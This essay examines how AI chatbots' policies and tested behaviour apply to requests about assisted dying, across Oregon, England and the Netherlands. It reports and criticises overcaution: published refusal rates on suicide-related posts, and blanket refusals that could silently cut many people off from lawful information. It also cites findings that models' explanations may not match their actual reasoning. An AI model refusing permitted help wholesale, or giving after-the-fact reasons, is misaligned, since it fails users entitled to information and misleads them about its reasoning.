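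Two other passages conflict when a terminally ill patient asks for help with an assisted death. Under the first, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business that deployed it has instructed. Under the second, when someone wants to do something lawful that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Assisted dying is lawful in Oregon, and an eligible patient is choosing for herself, so the second passage suggests that Claude should help. But it fits a mountaineer better than a patient, because the mountaineer hopes to survive. An assisted death also affects relatives, sometimes deeply, so one could dispute that it endangers only the patient.

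The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* makes the related criticism that it is unclear how Anthropic's guidelines rank. OpenAI's ranking at least makes it clear which rule takes priority, though here that rule might be the wrong one. Claude has more room to reach a sensible answer in a case nobody foresaw, but users are less able to predict that answer.

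Under Google's guidelines in 2025, its Gemini app could not give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and was supposed to present a range of views when a user asked for its opinion without giving their own. These two rules are compatible only if an outline of a legal procedure is not an instruction for suicide. Most supporters of assisted dying would agree that it isn't, but many opponents would not, so applying even these short guidelines means taking a side.

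These documents all describe what the companies intend. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect its spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Only tests can show how a model actually treats assisted dying.

### How models answer moral questions in tests

In the most relevant test, from 2024, Moore, Deshpande and Yang put some 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several large models, varying the wording and the language. The models were fairly consistent overall but less so on controversial topics, and euthanasia was one of the paper's main examples. Models further trained as chatbots were more consistent about women's rights, for instance, than about euthanasia. The 165 people in the study were also more consistent on some topics than on others.

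This inconsistency is a problem for patients, though one could defend it, since a model that learned from people who disagree might be expected to vary. A patient will usually ask her question only once, and she has no way of knowing that a different wording might have brought a different answer.

In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models and people moral dilemmas, some of which set costs and benefits against a moral rule. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so their advice reversed when the wording was reversed. People did not do this. The models also favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. A model with both biases might answer "no" when asked whether a doctor should help a patient to die, and also when asked whether the doctor should refuse to help. The researchers traced the biases to chatbot training, so a developer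 could probably reduce them.

The reasons models give also deserve some suspicion. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes that could save only one of two groups. They sorted the models' reasons into sixteen types, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable. Models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, and more to good outcomes when they chose first and explained afterwards.

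So if a chatbot said that assisted dying was wrong and then explained why, its explanation might differ from the reasoning it would have produced before giving that answer. This counts against letting models state a moral view, because the best argument for doing so was honesty. However, the dilemmas involved car crashes rather than end-of-life decisions, and newer models may behave differently. The models appealed most to outcomes when the two groups differed in age, and the researchers' list of outcomes included how many years a person had left and how much that person might still contribute. It is worth checking whether models reason this way about assisted dying, because it would be worrying if a chatbot did so when an 85-year-old asked whether she should go on living.

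Tests like this can also understate how often models refuse. Samway and colleagues required a choice, and when a model declined or ignored the format, they asked again, up to ten times. A patient who gets a refusal will probably not ask ten times. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, refusal depended heavily on the model. Depending on the source of the posts, Llama-3.1-8B declined to engage with 9% to 19% of those about suicide and self-harm, and GPT-4o-mini with 3% to 7%. Two patients with the same question could therefore get quite different responses because they use different apps.

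A user's language is a poor guide to what they need. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic translated survey questions into other languages and found that a model's answers did not reliably move closer to the opinions of those languages' speakers. On assisted dying, answers that did shift this way might be worse, because people who share a language can live under different laws. A Spanish speaker may live in Madrid, where euthanasia is legal, or in Mexico City, where it is not, and the law also differs between Oregon and England.

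Anthropic published a better test in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same task from opposite political sides, and scored whether a model put equal effort into both. Someone could adapt this to assisted dying by asking for letters to a newspaper for and against legalization, or for help explaining to a family why one patient has chosen an assisted death and why another patient has decided against it. A model that wrote three warm pages for one request and a stiff paragraph for the other would fail, even if it had never expressed an opinion.

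### Conscientious objection by a machine

Doctors who object to assisted dying may generally refuse to take part, but countries differ on what those doctors still owe the patient. In Ontario an objecting doctor must make an effective referral, which means connecting the patient with someone who is willing, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld this duty in 2019. In New Zealand the doctor need only tell the patient about the objection and about an official group that can supply another doctor's name. Some objectors reject even that, because they think a person who refuses to do a wrong should not have to help find somebody who will.

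The law protects doctors who object to assisted dying because forcing people to act against their conscience is a serious matter. It isn't clear that a model has a conscience to protect. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector, but here the objection would more likely be the company's, trained into the model. That makes the company more like a religious hospital than an individual doctor. The company's leaders may sincerely object, but they won't take part in the conversation.

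A model's refusal can also affect many more people than one doctor's. If one doctor in ten refused to discuss assisted dying, and each decided independently, a patient who asked three doctors would have a one in a thousand chance of being refused by all of them. If a model refuses, it will probably refuse every time, and so will every app built on it. A handful of companies make the models that most people use, so a few decisions could prevent a large part of the public from getting this information from AI. Patients could still search the web, but they may not realise that they need to, particularly if the model leaves assisted dying out of an answer without mentioning the omission.

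Scale also makes helping too readily more dangerous, because a model that misjudged suicidal users would do so everywhere it was used. Anthropic's constitution suggests thinking about both mistakes by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response for the group as a whole. Of a thousand people who ask how to apply for an assisted death, many will probably be ill, some will be relatives or students, and a few may be in immediate danger. A bare refusal fails most of them, but a model would serve nearly everyone by explaining the lawful route, giving no means of self-harm and asking how the person is doing.

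A doctor's duty to refer applies only partly to AI models. A doctor may control a patient's access to the procedure and a chatbot doesn't, so in that respect the company behind the chatbot owes its users less. But the company also has a weaker excuse for refusing to refer, because a doctor has to choose a colleague and send a patient she knows, whereas a model only has to mention that a public service exists. Even a company that considers assisted dying wrong could accept the New Zealand version, in which its model tells the user plainly that it won't discuss assisted dying and that the health service can. The January 2026 constitution already has a similar general rule, which requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

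### One request from three people

Suppose three people send a chatbot the same message: "I want to apply for an assisted death. Can you help me prepare the application?" One is a woman in Oregon who has pancreatic cancer and a prognosis of four months. Another is a man in England with motor neurone disease. The third is a Dutch woman of 34 who has had severe depression since her teens. Each has told the chatbot about their own circumstances.

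| Policy | Oregon | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and refer | Names her doctor and the state health authority | Names his doctor and a palliative team, neither of whom can help him apply | Names her psychiatrist and a crisis line |
| Even-handed information | Explains the procedure, hospice care and the moral arguments | Explains that there is nothing to apply for at home, what other countries allow, and his options for care | Explains the due care criteria, the dispute about psychiatric cases and further treatment |
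| Help with whatever is lawful | Helps with the written request and questions for her doctor | Has to work out which help would be lawful | Helps her set out her history for a doctor |
| State a moral view | Tells her whether it thinks she should apply | Tells him, and perhaps criticises the law | Tells her whether it thinks she should keep trying treatment |

The woman in Oregon is the easiest to help. State law provides a standard form for the written request, which two witnesses must sign. A model could explain who may act as a witness, work out the earliest dates the law allows and help her list questions for her doctor. If she has not been offered hospice care, it could tell her how to get it. Her doctor and a second doctor will then check her diagnosis and her capacity, so they should catch any mistake the model has made.

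The man in England cannot apply for an assisted death there, though a model trained before the Commons rejected the bill might give him the outdated answer that a law is on its way. He may be asking about travelling to Switzerland, which would not be a crime for him. But assisting or encouraging a suicide is a crime in England, and his wife could face a police investigation if she booked the flights. Prosecutors seldom charge relatives who act out of compassion, but the couple can't count on that.

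Under the old OpenAI rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, a model might oddly tell him how to arrange the journey but refuse to tell his wife, because she may be planning a crime and he is not. British doctors have a simpler rule from their regulator, the General Medical Council, which tells them to listen, to explain that assisting a suicide is a crime, and to limit their advice to lawful clinical options. A chatbot that copied this would withhold facts about Swiss law that he could find in a minute. The model would do better to explain the law in both countries, including the risk to his wife, and to make sure he knows that he may refuse a ventilator and have his symptoms treated if he does. It could reasonably decline to draft a letter to the Swiss organisation. He may well feel that this abandons him just when he needs help, and anyone who thinks he has a right to an assisted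 death will agree.

The Dutch woman may lawfully ask for assisted dying, but she may also be in danger tonight. The model has to check whether she is safe first and keep watching for signs of danger afterwards, because a psychiatric patient's request can take many months to assess and the wait may become hard to bear. If she is safe for now, the model can help her list the treatments she has had, when she had them and why they stopped, since few people could put that together from memory after fifteen years of illness.

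The model should not write her reasons for her, because the doctor who has to be convinced relies partly on how she explains them. A model could turn four hesitant sentences into a calm and persuasive page, hiding the hesitation, which might be what the doctor most needs to see. If she wants to die on some days and not on others, the letter should show it. This applies to the woman in Oregon too, though her form requires little in her own words.

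The chatbot can't verify any of the facts that distinguish these three people, including where they live, whether the diagnoses are real, and whether the person typing is the patient. A son could write "I want to apply" in his mother's name. The new Model Spec has guidance on using memories and earlier conversations, which could help if the Dutch woman wrote in March that she had planned to kill herself. Mowshowitz notes that the guidance also warns models against overgeneralizing from such context. The warning is reasonable because families share devices and people recover.

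Some kinds of help are safer than others when the facts are uncertain. If the son uses the chatbot to learn what his mother's form requires, she still has to speak to two doctors herself, but if he has it write a moving account of her suffering, he may mislead those doctors. A suicidal user could act within hours without seeing a doctor, so the model should act on signs of a crisis even though it can't confirm them.

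### What the law can decide

A policy of helping with whatever is lawful would still require the developer to make moral judgments, partly because the law is not always clear. A model that simply classified assisted dying as "legal" or "illegal" would mislead people in Australia, where state and federal law conflict, and in France, where nobody can apply for it yet.

The law can also permit things that a decent company should not help with. Suppose a country let relatives apply on behalf of a disabled adult who had never asked to die. A developer should refuse to help with such an application, even though it would be lawful. But a developer that refuses can no longer claim to leave the morality to legislators, because it has judged that the patient's own request matters more than the statute.

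The answer to a moral question also doesn't change when a vote goes the other way. The Commons rejected the English bill by sixteen votes. If nine members had changed sides, it would have passed that stage, but the arguments about coercion and suffering would have been just as strong. A model that presented assisted dying as reasonable in one country and shocking in another, merely because of how the votes had gone, would mislead users in both.

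Ignoring the law would be worse for the people who ask. If a company refused to help everywhere, the woman in Oregon would lose help with a lawful form because other countries' parliaments had voted against assisted dying. If it helped everywhere, it could lead the Englishman's wife into a criminal investigation without warning her. The law is also among the most important facts for all three to know, because it determines whom they can ask and how long they will have to wait.

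The law should determine what the model says about the procedure, who may help, and what could happen to those who do. It should also limit what the model does, but not what it explains. It should not affect how the model describes the moral dispute, which should be the same in Portland and London, or whether the model asks a frightened person if she is safe. When a user asks what the model thinks, the least bad reply is to say that it doesn't take sides on this and offer to go through the strongest reasons on each side, starting with the side the user finds harder to understand.

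Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could make this much easier to check by each publishing how their models should answer these three people. A hospice nurse or a campaigner could then compare the real answers with the intended ones, and people who disagreed with a company's policy would at least know what it was.
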